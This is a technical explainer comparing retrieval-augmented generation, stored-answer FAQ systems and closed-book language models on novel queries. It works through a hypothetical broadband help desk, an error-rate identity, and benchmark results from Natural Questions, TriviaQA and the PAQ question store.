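# Retrieval-augmented generation on novel queries, compared with stored answers and model memory

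## Three ways to hold answers, and what makes a query novel

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method for answering questions automatically. A retriever fetches documents relevant to a query, and a language model, the generator, writes an answer with those documents in its input. A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict the next word or word-piece, and the numbers it learns, its parameters, also hold many facts. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) described RAG under that name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, using Wikipedia as the corpus, the collection of documents available to the retriever. Web search by a chat assistant is another form of the same method.

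Two other designs also answer queries. A stored-answer system, such as the FAQ bot on a shop's website, matches a query to a stored question and returns the answer saved with it unchanged. A parametric-only, or "closed-book", model answers from its parameters, without any supplied documents.

Developers build and tune each of these designs on one set of queries, and users then ask others. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, treat this as normal for deployed systems and note that it makes errors more likely. The gap between the two sets of queries is usually called distribution shift, and a query unlike the earlier ones is a novel query. What goes wrong on a novel query depends on the design and on what is new about the query.

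### One help-desk question, asked twice

A hypothetical broadband company stores the question "How do I return my router?" with an answer written by someone on its support team: post the router in the prepaid bag within 30 days of the end of your contract. A customer types "how do i send my router back".

The stored-answer system finds the entry and returns its answer word for word. The RAG system fetches the company's returns page and writes much the same answer in new words. The parametric-only model has no page to work from. Its training text probably included many returns policies but little or nothing about this company, so it is likely to give a plausible generic policy, such as asking for a label and sending the router back within 14 days. The general steps are right, but this company has a different deadline.

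A second customer types "how do i send my router back, i've already moved abroad". Nobody wrote an answer to that question, but a rule deep in the company's equipment terms covers it. The prepaid bag works only in domestic post, and a customer who has left the country keeps the router and pays £40.

The stored-answer system returns the prepaid-bag answer again, because that is still the nearest entry in the store. The answer is still correct for the customers it was written for, so the mistake is hard for the company to spot. The parametric-only model produces something about couriers and customs forms. With RAG, the answer depends on what the retriever fetches. If the fetched documents include the equipment terms, the generator can write the £40 answer, which is not in the store. If the retriever returns only the ordinary returns page, the generator either writes that the page does not cover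 moves abroad or wrongly applies it and tells the customer to use a prepaid bag that won't work from abroad.

Some working help desks combine designs. *Beyond-RAG* (2024) describes a tool for call-centre staff that runs matching and generation side by side. In its sample dialogue about a Wi-Fi plan, the human agent picks from six suggested questions. Three come from the FAQ database, and a language model has just written the other three. The agent has to notice when a stored question does not quite fit.

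### What each system computes

*PAQ* (Lewis, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes the simplest form of the stored-answer design. The system stores N question-answer pairs, (q1, a1) to (qN, aN). For a query q, it finds the pair (q′, a′) whose question is most relevant to q and returns a′. An editor can inspect, correct or delete the matched pair without retraining anything, but the system can return at most N different answers.

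A common way to measure which texts are "most relevant" is to compare their embeddings with the query's. An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a neural network computes from a piece of text. The network is trained to give texts with related meanings vectors that are close together. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) uses 768 numbers per text and scores a question against a passage by the dot product of their vectors, which is the sum of the products of the numbers in matching positions. In the paper's example, a passage about the villain Sauron answers "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" without containing the words "bad guy". Keyword search has trouble finding such a passage, but embeddings can match it to the question by meaning. Finding the closest vectors is called similarity search. *The Faiss library*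 (Douze, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to do it. Comparing the query with every stored vector is exact but slow for a large collection, while using an index is fast but sometimes misses the closest vectors.

A nearest-neighbour search returns the closest stored item even when a novel query is far from everything stored. Douze and colleagues also define a variant that returns only items within a set radius, and so may return nothing. A similarity threshold on a stored-answer system works this way. Even with a threshold, distance is only a proxy for whether a stored answer is right for the query. The two router queries share a topic and most of their words, so their vectors are probably close together, and the half-sentence that changes the right answer may barely move the vector. The benchmarks in *The Faiss library* do not test this, because they draw queries and stored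 vectors from the same distribution.

A parametric-only model defines a probability p(y | x) for every possible answer y to a query x. It samples an answer from that distribution one word-piece at a time, with each draw conditional on the ones before, so it produces an output for any query, however odd. Liu, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Generalization in Open Domain Question Answering*, found evidence that on unfamiliar questions such models often give answers that belong to superficially similar training questions. A stored-answer system makes a similar error when it retrieves a bad match, but a parametric-only model leaves no matched pair to inspect.

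RAG puts a document z between the query and the answer:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z), summed over the k documents z that score highest for x.

The first factor is the retriever's dot-product score turned into a weight. The second is the probability the generator assigns to an answer given the query and document z. In a made-up example, the retriever gives the returns page a weight of 0.7 and the equipment terms 0.3. Given the returns page, the generator assigns probability 0.9 to the prepaid-bag answer and 0.05 to the £40 answer. Given the equipment terms, it assigns them 0.1 and 0.85. The bag answer then scores 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, and the £40 answer scores 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.29. If the retriever's two weights are swapped, the scores become 0.34 and 0.61, so the £40 answer now scores higher even though the generator's probabilities stay the same.

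In that version, one document accounts for a whole answer. A second version recomputes the sum at every word-piece, so one answer can combine several documents. Other systems drop the sum and place all the retrieved text in a single input, but they still depend on the retriever. In *Sufficient Context*, for example, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give their models up to 6,000 word-pieces of retrieved text at once.

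### Five ways for a query to be new

*Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2020) sorts test questions by whether the question, or at least its answer, appeared in the training data. Liu and colleagues sort them by the parts of the question. Adding two practical matters, dates and missing documents, gives five kinds of question worth distinguishing.

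1. New wording of a known question. A training set contains "who does max voice in a goofy movie" and a user asks "who plays max voice in a goofy movie". The stored answer is still right, so only the matching is under test.
2. New question with a known answer. A customer asks how long she has to send back a TV box. The right answer, 30 days, is already in the store, but under routers. A stored-answer system gets this right only by matching what is strictly the wrong question.
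3. New answer or entity. The company launches a signal booster that no earlier question mentions. A parametric-only model has little or nothing to recall about it, while RAG needs one document that describes it.
4. A fact newer than the system. The £40 fee rises to £55 on Monday. Someone has to edit the store, update the corpus or retrain the model, and until then all three can return the old figure.
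5. A question outside the corpus. A customer asks whether the router interferes with a hearing aid, and no company document mentions hearing aids. The retriever will still fetch something. Any real answer has to come out of the generator's parameters.

The original RAG paper tested the fourth kind. Lewis and colleagues listed 82 world leaders' posts that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked their system who held each one. With a copy of Wikipedia from the matching year, it answered 70% correctly for 2016 and 68% for 2018. Accuracy fell to 12% when it used the 2018 copy for the 2016 leaders, and to 4% when it used the 2016 copy for the 2018 leaders. Replacing the documents updated the system's answers without retraining.

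Real queries can belong to more than one of these kinds. The customer who has moved abroad asks what Liu and colleagues call a compositional question, one whose parts have all appeared in earlier questions but not in this combination. The answer is also new. This kind of novelty is difficult for a stored-answer system because each familiar part makes it more likely to match the question to an entry that is only nearly right.

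### False, unfaithful or silent

Factuality is agreement with the world. Faithfulness, also called grounding, is agreement with the text an answer draws on or cites, whether or not that text is true. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) already used both terms. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) explains that an output that departs from its source is unfaithful even when it is correct, and that a false claim is a factual failure whatever the source contains.

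If the router fee has gone up to £55 but the retrieved terms still list £40, a system that answers "£40" is faithful to the terms but factually wrong. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of the reverse, in which a passage states that "water has a smell" and a summary states that water is odourless. The summary is true but unfaithful to the passage. The remaining outcome is abstention, where the system replies, for example, that the help pages do not cover returns from abroad and gives a phone number.

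The word "hallucination" is used for both kinds of failure, and what a test counts depends on which meaning it uses. *HalluLens* (2025) objects to treating hallucination as another name for factual error. It defines hallucination as inconsistency with the input or the training data, so an answer that was correct when the model learned it but is now outdated does not count. This distinction makes no difference to a customer who pays the wrong fee, but it matters to whoever has to fix the system. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that checking factuality requires an outside authority on what is true, while checking an answer against the supplied evidence does not.

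Checking against evidence is also hard. Bao and colleagues had annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, label summaries on which automatic detectors disagreed. In the first round, before discussion, the annotators' agreement was sometimes no better than chance. These cases were chosen to be hard, but the low agreement is a reason to treat small differences between published faithfulness scores with some care.

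### Where the wrong answers come from

Coverage, written c, is the share of queries for which the retrieved material contains the correct answer. Split all queries on that basis. Where the answer is present, the system still gets a fraction e1 wrong, through misreading or a bad combination of facts. Where it is absent, the system either abstains or answers anyway. Let g be the share of those queries that it answers, and e2 the share of those answers that are wrong. The two groups of queries do not overlap and together make up the whole, so their contributions add:

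P(wrong) = c·e1 + (1 − c)·g·e2

"Wrong" here means factually wrong. The same expression fits a stored-answer system if c is the share of queries whose answer is in the store. In that case e2 is close to 1, because the returned answer belongs to a different question. A parametric-only model has no documents, so c is 0 and the expression reduces to g·e2.

Joren and colleagues divide queries in a similar way but use a looser test. They call a context sufficient if it supports some plausible answer, true or not, so the outdated page listing £40 would pass their test, although it counts as uncovered in the identity. Like Kamath and colleagues, they also use "coverage" differently, to mean the share of questions a system answers at all.

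The examples use made-up values to illustrate the identity. Throughout, e1 = 0.02, e2 = 0.7, and the system is assumed to abstain only when the answer is absent.

| Coverage c | Answering rate g | Wrong, answer present | Wrong, answer absent | Wrong in total | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 1.9% | 3.2% | about 5% | 0.5% |
| 0.60 | 0.9 | 1.2% | 25.2% | about 26% | 4% |
| 0.60 | 0.2 | 1.2% | 5.6% | about 7% | 32% |

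The first row might be a help desk receiving the questions it planned for. In the second, the only change is that more customers ask questions the retrieved pages do not answer, and errors rise fivefold. Each ten-point fall in coverage adds about six points of error, because the error rate is 0.02 on covered queries and 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 on uncovered ones. The third row keeps the poor coverage and cuts the answering rate. That removes about 20 points of error, but correct answers without support, which are lucky or well-informed guesses, also fall from 10.8% of all queries to 2.4%. A system that could distinguish its good guesses from its bad ones would lose fewer correct answers, and e2 would drop along with g.

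For a private help desk, e2 = 0.7 may well be too low. In the original RAG experiments, Lewis and colleagues report 11.8% accuracy on search-engine questions when no retrieved document held the answer. If the model always answered, as its training would lead it to do, e2 was about 0.88. Joren and colleagues find that stronger models are correct 35–62% of the time on insufficient context, so g·e2 is at most somewhere between 0.38 and 0.65. Some of those correct answers come from yes-or-no questions, where a guess has even odds of being right, and some from facts the models could already recall. Neither guessing nor recall helps much with a question about one company's fee for customers abroad.

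Operators can set the answering rate g more directly than the other terms, through an instruction or a threshold. In *Banking Done Right* (2025), the prompt for a retail bank's FAQ agent forbids anything not explicitly in the supplied FAQ text and prescribes a polite fallback message for doubtful cases. Another line of the same prompt lets the agent handle general financial enquiries from common financial knowledge, which allows it to answer from the model's memory. Incentives can also push g too high. *MFBE* (2023), a paper on FAQ matching, measures a support system's success as the fraction of customer queries it responds to automatically, and a system can raise that figure by answering when it should not.

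Confidence thresholds can be unreliable on unfamiliar questions. Kamath and colleagues tested a question-answering model on an even mix of familiar and unfamiliar questions and let it abstain whenever its own probability for the answer was low. The model could answer 48% of the questions while keeping 80% accuracy on those it answered. It was overconfident on the unfamiliar questions, so the threshold let through too many wrong answers. A separate classifier, trained on some unfamiliar examples to predict the model's mistakes, raised the share answered to 56% at the same accuracy.

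The table also holds e1 fixed as coverage falls, but e1 may be higher for novel queries. Liu and colleagues observed that many passages containing the correct answer gave too little surrounding context for the model to locate it. If e1 is 0.2 in the last row, total error rises from about 7% to about 18%, and 12 of those 18 points come from queries whose answer was in the retrieved text. Abstaining when documents are missing would not prevent those errors.

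## Natural Questions: repeated and new questions compared

The worked examples in the last section used invented error rates. In a 2020 study of overlap between test and training questions, Lewis and colleagues measured how stored answers, model memory and retrieval performed on the same test questions, and scored repeated and new questions separately. The systems they tested are now old, but few later comparisons cover all three designs and also separate repeated questions from new ones. Scores for current models come at the end of this section.

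### How much of a test set is a repeat

The study covers three public datasets of short factual questions. Natural Questions (NQ) contains queries people typed into Google, with answers that paid annotators marked in Wikipedia articles. The version used here has 79,168 training questions and 3,610 test questions. TriviaQA comes from trivia websites and has 78,785 training questions and 11,313 test questions. WebQuestions also comes from search-engine queries and has 3,778 training questions and 2,032 test questions. The training and test sets are random splits, and no test question exactly duplicates a training question.

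Choosing test questions at random still leaves many near-duplicates of training questions. To find repeated answers, Lewis and colleagues used a program to match answers, ignoring case, punctuation and articles. They counted a test question as having a repeated answer if any of its accepted answers was also accepted for a training question. People had to identify repeated questions, because automatic paraphrase detection misses some paraphrases and wrongly flags other questions. Three expert annotators took 1,000 random test questions from each dataset, compared each with up to 50 training questions that had similar answers, and marked whether any had the same meaning. Two people labelled a sample of 100 questions, and their labels agreed 93% of the time.

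In NQ, 63.6% of test questions had an answer that also appeared in the training set, and 32.5% were repeats of a training question. The figures were 71.7% and 33.6% for TriviaQA, and 57.9% and 27.5% for WebQuestions. The team inspected 100 of the repeats and found that 81 differed from the training question by only a word or two. Training and test data overlap in other language tasks too. Elangovan, He and Verspoor (2021), in *Memorization vs. Generalization*, found that scores for extracting protein interactions from text fell by more than ten points when training and test sentences came from different documents.

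About 33% of the NQ test set is therefore repeated questions, 31% is new questions with a known answer, and 36% is questions with a new answer.

### Seven systems on the same questions

Two of the seven are stored-answer systems that use the training set as the store. One finds the nearest question with TF-IDF, which counts shared words and gives rare words more weight. The other uses embeddings from the dense passage retriever described earlier.

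Two more are closed-book models, BART and the larger T5-11B. Developers first train such a model on general text (pre-training) and then, more briefly, on question-answer pairs (fine-tuning). T5-11B has 11 billion parameters and had an extra round of pre-training meant to improve its recall of facts.

The last three retrieve from Wikipedia. DPR copies its answer from a retrieved passage. RAG, the original system of that name, generates its answer with BART. Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD) gives 100 retrieved passages to a T5 model, which can draw on all of them as it writes the answer.

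Scores are exact match, the percentage of answers identical to a reference answer after the same clean-up of case, punctuation and articles.

| System | Design | All questions | Repeated question | New question, known answer | New answer | Correct answers that come from repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF nearest neighbour | Stored answers | 22.2 | 56.8 | 4.1 | 0.0 | 94% |
| Dense nearest neighbour | Stored answers | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 | 91% |
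| BART | Closed-book | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 | 86% |
| T5-11B | Closed-book | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 | 71% |
| DPR | Retrieval | 41.3 | 69.4 | 34.6 | 19.3 | 56% |
| RAG | Retrieval | 44.5 | 70.7 | 34.9 | 24.8 | 54% |
| FiD | Retrieval | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 | 46% |

The last column, which is not in the study, weights each group's score by the group's share of the test set. It is approximate, since totals calculated this way differ from the published ones by up to 2.5 points.

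The two nearest-neighbour systems score 0.0 on new answers because the store does not contain them. For known answers, the store holds the right answer under a different question, and the better system returns it 7% of the time. In the last section's example, a customer asking about returning a TV box would rarely get the 30-day answer stored for routers. On repeated questions, though, the very simple dense nearest-neighbour system scores 69.4, the same as DPR, which searches all of Wikipedia. On TriviaQA's repeats, it scores slightly higher than DPR, 81.5 to 80.4.

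BART seems to do little more than a nearest-neighbour system. Its total is almost the same as dense nearest neighbour's, and Lewis and colleagues conclude that it cannot produce answers missing from its fine-tuning data. T5-11B has the best score on repeated questions, 77.2, about six points above FiD, but scores only 22.2 on known answers and 9.4 on new ones. The 9.4 may be slightly too high, because T5-11B's developers also fine-tuned it on a development set that the overlap count left out, so a few of its "new" questions may be repeats.

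BART and RAG give the cleanest comparison in the table because RAG's generator is also BART. Adding retrieval raises the score by 3 points on repeated questions, 25 on new questions with known answers, and 24 on new questions with new answers.

DPR trails RAG mainly on new answers. FiD beats RAG by less than a point on repeats, 13 points on known answers and 10 on new ones. FiD differs from RAG in the number of passages and the generator, so the table doesn't show which difference helped. Even FiD misses about two-thirds of the questions with new answers. None of the seven systems could abstain, so nearly every miss is an answer that a user would have to recognise as wrong.

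Some of the misses are correct answers in the wrong form. Under exact match, "13 March 624 CE" is wrong if the reference is "624 CE", and NQ has an average of only 1.2 accepted answers per question, against 13.7 for TriviaQA. This probably hurts the new-answer group most. That group includes answers such as "1,020 – 1,080 kg", which is unlikely to match any training answer and is also hard to reproduce character for character. Common answers such as countries and famous people mostly fall in the other groups, as Lewis and colleagues point out. Part of the drop from left to right in the table therefore occurs because the answers are rarer and harder to write in the expected form. This affects all the systems, so it does not explain the gap between BART and RAG.

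On WebQuestions, by contrast, T5-11B scores 22.0 on new answers, about level with RAG at 21.1 and DPR at 22.2. (The study has no FiD score for this dataset.) BART scores 1.6 on the same questions, so fine-tuning alone did not supply the answers. The small training set, about a twentieth the size of NQ's, probably explains the result. Liu and colleagues note that many WebQuestions entities are common and count as new only because the training set is so small. T5-11B is large enough that it had probably learned about many of them in pre-training.

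### New combinations and new entities

Liu and colleagues used the same datasets to study what makes a new question hard. Software split each question into its question word, verb, named entities and remaining phrases, and four expert annotators checked the resulting categories. An overlap question paraphrases a training question. The compositional questions described earlier are new combinations, such as "What is the most popular religion in Sweden" when the training set has the same question about Ukraine. A new-entity question names something absent from the training questions, such as the Pinkerton Detective Agency. The categories depend only on the question, so a new-entity question can still have a familiar answer.

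For NQ, this gave 837 overlap questions, 1,105 new combinations and 597 new-entity questions, together about 70% of the test set. The exact-match scores are below. RePAQ is a stored-answer system with a far larger store, the 65 million generated question-answer pairs in PAQ, which the next section covers.

| System | Overlap | New combination | New entity |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | 78.9 | 40.0 | 47.7 |
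| RePAQ | 78.6 | 34.2 | 36.9 |
| RAG | 75.8 | 30.4 | 37.7 |
| DPR | 71.3 | 25.9 | 33.8 |
| T5-11B | 81.5 | 17.5 | 12.6 |
| BART | 76.3 | 5.9 | 3.4 |

The closed-book models do worse on new entities than on new combinations, as one might expect, since they have to recall something about the entity. More than half of T5-11B's answers to new-entity questions had appeared as answers in its training set.

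With retrieval the order is reversed, and questions about new entities are the easier kind. An unfamiliar name does little harm as long as the passages contain it. Liu and colleagues tested this on FiD by replacing the unfamiliar name with a familiar one in 100 questions and their passages. The answer stayed the same in 73 cases, and some of the changes in the other 27 came from faulty replacements.

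Answers to new combinations go wrong in two ways. First, a familiar entity brings in many passages with plausible wrong answers. For "How many farmers are there in the USA", the system had a passage with the right figure, 3.2 million, but answered 2.2 million, the number of farms in the same Wikipedia article. Among new combinations, accuracy fell as the entity became more common in the training questions. Second, a passage may contain the answer but too little context to show that it is correct. Asked who played Mary in *Christmas with the Kranks*, FiD named Julie Gonzalo instead of Felicity Huffman. The retrieved text named both actresses as cast members, but no passage mentioned both Mary and the film.

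Weaker retrieval explains part of the lower accuracy on new questions. DPR's top 100 passages contain the answer for 92.0% of overlap questions, 82.4% of new combinations and 83.1% of new-entity questions. The last two figures are almost equal, so retrieval coverage cannot explain why new combinations are harder than new-entity questions.

If FiD received the same 100 passages, these figures also put bounds on e1, the error rate when the answer is present. FiD missed 60.0% of new combinations. Missing passages can account for at most 17.6 points of that, so in at least 42.4 points the answer was in the passages. Dividing by the 82.4% coverage gives an e1 of at least 51%. For overlap questions, the same figures give an e1 of at most 23%, so e1 rises steeply on new questions. It includes cases like the *Kranks* question, which no generator could have got right from those passages, and correct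 answers that exact match rejected.

Liu and colleagues also gave FiD one passage containing the answer and replaced the rest with random ones, which removed the plausible but wrong passages. The score rose from 40.0 to 46.1 on new combinations and from 47.7 to 54.0 on new entities, so the near-miss passages had been lowering scores by about six points. FiD still got more than half of the new combinations wrong. With only random passages, it correctly answered 5.1% of overlap questions, against 78.9% normally. T5-11B correctly answers 81.5% of those questions with no text. FiD's high score on overlap questions therefore depends on the retrieved text, although its training on similar questions probably helps it choose the right answer from that text.

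The documents in both studies also cover the questions unusually well. Annotators marked the NQ answers in Wikipedia, and the systems search Wikipedia, so the corpus should contain nearly every answer, though not always in the edition the annotators used. The broadband company in the last section can't be sure its help pages are as complete. The retrieval systems' scores therefore show how well they answer new queries that the documents cover.

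### New to fine-tuning, old to pre-training

In both studies, "new" means absent from the fine-tuning questions. The pre-training text may still contain the relevant fact. Neither study checked whether it did, and for most models nobody outside the developer could.

Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, searched the public pre-training text of nanochat, a family of small language models, for answers to the 3,610 NQ questions. For each question, they searched the text's 97 million web documents and looked for the accepted answer in the top 100 results. A second language model then confirmed that the passage answered the question. By this method, 66.2% of the questions had an answer in the pre-training text. With no documents supplied, a nanochat model with 1.9 billion parameters correctly answered 19.6% of the questions that had an answer in the text and 0.8% of the rest.

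Given that gap, T5-11B's 9.4 on "new answers" is probably an average over questions whose answers were in its pre-training text and questions whose answers were not. Its score on the second group may be close to zero. If so, the closed-book column for new answers overstates how well model memory would do on a query about something unpublished, such as one company's fee.

Documents help even when a fact was in the pre-training text. On the questions with a confirmed answer, the same nanochat model rose from 19.6% to 46.8% when Gu and colleagues gave it a passage containing the answer. Earlier exposure still helped somewhat. On SQuAD, a dataset of questions about particular Wikipedia paragraphs, a slightly larger nanochat model was always given the right paragraph. It scored 72.1% where the answer was also in its pre-training text and 61.0% where it was not. The first group may contain easier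 questions, so the eleven-point gap may not all be due to memory.

### Current models

*When Context Misleads* (Jin, Yang and Chen, 2026) reports NQ scores for five open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on a sample of 500 questions. The models scored between 32.6% and 39.2% without documents and between 61.4% and 74.8% with them.

| Model | NQ, closed-book | NQ, with passages | TriviaQA, closed-book | TriviaQA, with passages |
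|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 35.4 | 74.8 | 62.0 | 88.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 37.2 | 74.2 | 65.6 | 90.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 37.8 | 73.2 | 69.8 | 88.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 39.2 | 61.4 | 66.2 | 77.4 |
| Phi-4 14B | 32.6 | 71.0 | 66.6 | 87.2 |

The closed-book NQ scores are in the same range as T5-11B's 36.6 from 2020, but a third of T5-11B's test questions repeated its fine-tuning questions. On the other two-thirds it scored about 15%, by the same weighting as before. Jin and colleagues used their models as released, without fine-tuning them on NQ. If the developers did not fine-tune them on NQ either, which is hard to verify, recall has roughly doubled. The scoring also differs a little, since Jin and colleagues accept any listed alias of an answer.

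For the scores with passages, Jin and colleagues gave each model a passage known to contain the answer, mixed with distracting ones, instead of running a search. Coverage is therefore 100% by design, whereas a live retriever would sometimes miss the passage. Even with that passage supplied, a quarter to nearly two-fifths of the NQ answers failed the match. Mistral-7B has the best closed-book score on NQ and the worst with passages, so a good closed-book score does not show that a model will use documents well.

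These are small and medium-sized models, and closed-book NQ scores for the largest ones are harder to find because some developers have moved to other tests. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on an open model with 1.6 trillion parameters, omits NQ but includes TriviaQA. The model scored 85.6 on TriviaQA without documents, with five example questions in its prompt. FiD, the best retrieval system of the 2020 study, scored 67.6 with 100 Wikipedia passages. A very large model can now answer questions of this sort from memory better than the older retrieval systems could.

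That may not extend far to novel queries. TriviaQA's questions came from public websites, and DeepSeek trained the model on 33 trillion word-pieces of text, much of it from the web, so the training text included many of the facts and perhaps some of the questions. On SimpleQA Verified, a harder set of short factual questions, the same model scored 55.2. Much of that set's difficulty comes from rarer facts, which a later section covers.

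None of these current scores separates repeated from new questions, and the old division would mean little for a model trained on much of the web. It is more useful to ask which queries gain from retrieval. Dado, Carmel and Kurland (2026) measured this for each question in *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering*, using a real search over Wikipedia. They had Falcon3, a 10-billion-parameter model, answer 3,600 questions from each of three datasets with and without retrieved passages, and compared the quality of the two answers. Because exact match ignores errors elsewhere in a long answer, they used small language models to judge how closely each answer matched the reference answer's meaning.

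Retrieval improved answers on average on all three datasets, NQ, TriviaQA and HotpotQA. Most of the average gain came from a minority of questions with large gains, while for many others retrieval changed little. On HotpotQA, where questions need facts from more than one article, retrieval made the answer worse for over 30% of questions. Dado and colleagues then trained models to predict the gain for each question. Using retrieved passages only where the prediction was favourable gave better answers than always using them. The question's wording and word statistics alone did not predict the gain at all. Useful predictors needed at least the retrieved passages, and the best also used the generated answer.

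## PAQ: answering from 65 million stored question–answer pairs

The nearest-neighbour systems in the last section scored zero on questions with new answers because their store held only the training pairs. Their failure could be due to the method itself or to the small store. In the PAQ paper, Lewis and colleagues kept the method and enlarged the store. PAQ, short for "Probably Asked Questions", contains 65 million question–answer pairs that software generated from Wikipedia, and a system called RePAQ searches them.

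### Writing the questions in advance

The pipeline starts with Wikipedia cut into 21 million passages of 100 words each.

1. Passage selection. A classifier scores each passage by how likely people are to ask about it. It learned this from passages that answer NQ questions, set against random passages and other passages from the same articles. The top 10 million go forward.
2. Answer extraction. Two programs mark phrases that could be answers. One takes every named entity, and the other, trained on NQ, takes the eight likeliest phrases in each passage. Together they mark 165.7 million.
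3. Question generation. A BART model reads a passage with one phrase marked and writes a question that the phrase answers. For some phrases the pipeline keeps four versions. This gives 279.2 million different questions.
4. Global filtering. A FiD model trained on NQ answers each question by searching Wikipedia, with no hint of which passage the question came from. The pair stays only if FiD's answer matches the marked phrase. About 23% survive, or 64.9 million pairs.

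The filter is meant to remove questions that make sense only beside their source. For example, "Who won the final" has a clear answer only when read with an article about one tournament. Local filtering, which takes less compute, lets such questions through because it shows the model the source passage along with the question.

Global filtering also means that a retrieve-and-read system has already given every generated answer in the store, so PAQ in effect does its retrieval before anyone asks a question.

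Some of the pairs are wrong. Lewis and colleagues checked 50 questions by hand and found that 82% captured their passage accurately, while 16% misrepresented it. In one stored pair, the question is how many jerseys the basketball player Mitch Richmond has, and the answer is "2", which was his jersey number. A user whose question matches that pair gets the same wrong answer.

### Matching a query to a stored question

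RePAQ compares the embedding of the query with the embeddings of the stored questions. The datasets do not label which questions are paraphrases of each other, so Lewis and colleagues trained the embeddings by adapting RAG's method. For each training question, the retriever fetched other training pairs, a generator wrote an answer from each, and training favored pairs that made the right answer more probable. For "when was the last time anyone was on the moon", a pair about the last year astronauts landed there, with the answer "1972", helps the generator produce "December 1972". They removed the generator after training, so RePAQ returns a stored answer unchanged.

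An optional reranker reorders the 50 nearest pairs. It processes the query, stored question and stored answer as one text, whereas the retriever compares vectors computed separately. For "what is the meaning of the name didymus", the retriever's top match was a question about which language the name comes from, and the pair with the right answer, "twin", came fifth. Reranking is much slower, though. On the test machine, the system answered around 1,000 questions a second with the retriever alone and six with the largest reranker.

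### What a larger store changed

The table uses the NQ groups from the last section. BART appears three times because Lewis and colleagues also trained it closed-book on PAQ's question–answer pairs.

| System | Pairs stored or learned | All questions | Repeated question | New question, known answer | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense nearest neighbour | NQ training set | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |
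| RePAQ, retriever only | NQ and PAQ | 41.7 | 65.4 | 31.7 | 21.4 |
| RePAQ with reranker | NQ and PAQ | 47.3 | 73.5 | 39.7 | 26.0 |
| BART | NQ training set | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| BART | NQ and PAQ | 28.2 | 52.8 | 24.4 | 9.4 |
| BART | NQ and PAQ, then NQ again | 32.7 | 69.8 | 22.2 | 7.5 |

RePAQ scores 26.0 on new answers, close to RAG's 24.8 and well below FiD's 34.5. A system that only looks up stored answers can thus do about as well as one that generates them from retrieved documents, and the zeros came mostly from the small store. But when RePAQ is right, the stored question is a paraphrase of the user's question 89% of the time. PAQ already contains most of the "new" questions that RePAQ gets right, even though NQ's training set does not.

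BART was trained on the same pairs but reached at most 9.4 on new answers, so at its size, looking up a pair works far better than memorising it. Final training on NQ alone improved its recall of repeated questions, but it lost some of what it had learned from PAQ. Lewis and colleagues suggest that a larger model might memorise more of the pairs.

### Size, filtering and coverage

A second experiment varied only the store. These scores are for NQ's validation questions, a separate set from the test questions. (The paper counts 87.9 thousand NQ pairs, a little more than the 79,168 in the usual training set.)

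| Store | Filtering | Pairs | Retriever only | With reranker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ training pairs | n/a | 87.9 thousand | 27.9 | 31.8 |
| One generated question per answer | None | 58.0 million | 21.6 | 30.6 |
| One generated question per answer | Local | 31.7 million | 28.3 | 34.9 |
| One generated question per answer | Global | 14.1 million | 38.6 | 44.3 |
| Up to four questions per answer | Global | 53.8 million | 40.3 | 45.2 |
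| All of PAQ | Global | 64.9 million | 41.6 | 46.4 |

Storing more pairs did not help by itself. With 58 million unfiltered pairs, RePAQ scored slightly worse than with NQ's own pairs, and much worse without the reranker. Using the global filter to delete three-quarters of those pairs raised the score by nearly 14 points. Making the filtered store more than four times larger then added only about two points.

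Accuracy also depends on which passages the pairs come from. Chen, Verga and colleagues (2022), in *Augmenting Pre-trained Language Models with QA-Memory for Open-Domain Question Answering*, note that PAQ draws on only 9 million of about 20 million Wikipedia passages. They removed paraphrases from PAQ, which left 30 million pairs, and generated another 30 million from passages that PAQ had skipped. The new store was slightly smaller than PAQ and its new pairs had gone through a weaker filter, but it raised the score of their system, QAMAT, from 48.0 to 53.2 on TriviaQA and from 39.4 to 43.0 on WebQuestions. On NQ the scores were about the same, at 44.7 and 44.5. PAQ's passage selector was trained on NQ, so it had probably picked most of the passages that NQ questions need.

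### How well the pipeline guessed the questions

A cache stores questions that users have already asked, whereas PAQ's questions are generated in advance to cover what people are likely to ask. Its passage selector, one of its answer extractors and its filter were trained on NQ, and its question generator was trained on NQ and other question datasets, all of which helped it anticipate NQ's questions. In *An Efficient Memory-Augmented Transformer for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) attribute PAQ's good coverage of NQ and TriviaQA to this training. *Domain-matched Pre-training Tasks for Dense Retrieval* (2021) describes the overlap with NQ's test questions as intentional, since PAQ is meant to contain probable questions.

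About 9% of the test questions appear in PAQ word for word. The pipeline had tens of thousands of other questions typed into the same search engine to imitate, but it was not trained on the test questions themselves, so this is not a leak in the ordinary sense. A help desk with a newly launched product has no comparable set of questions to imitate.

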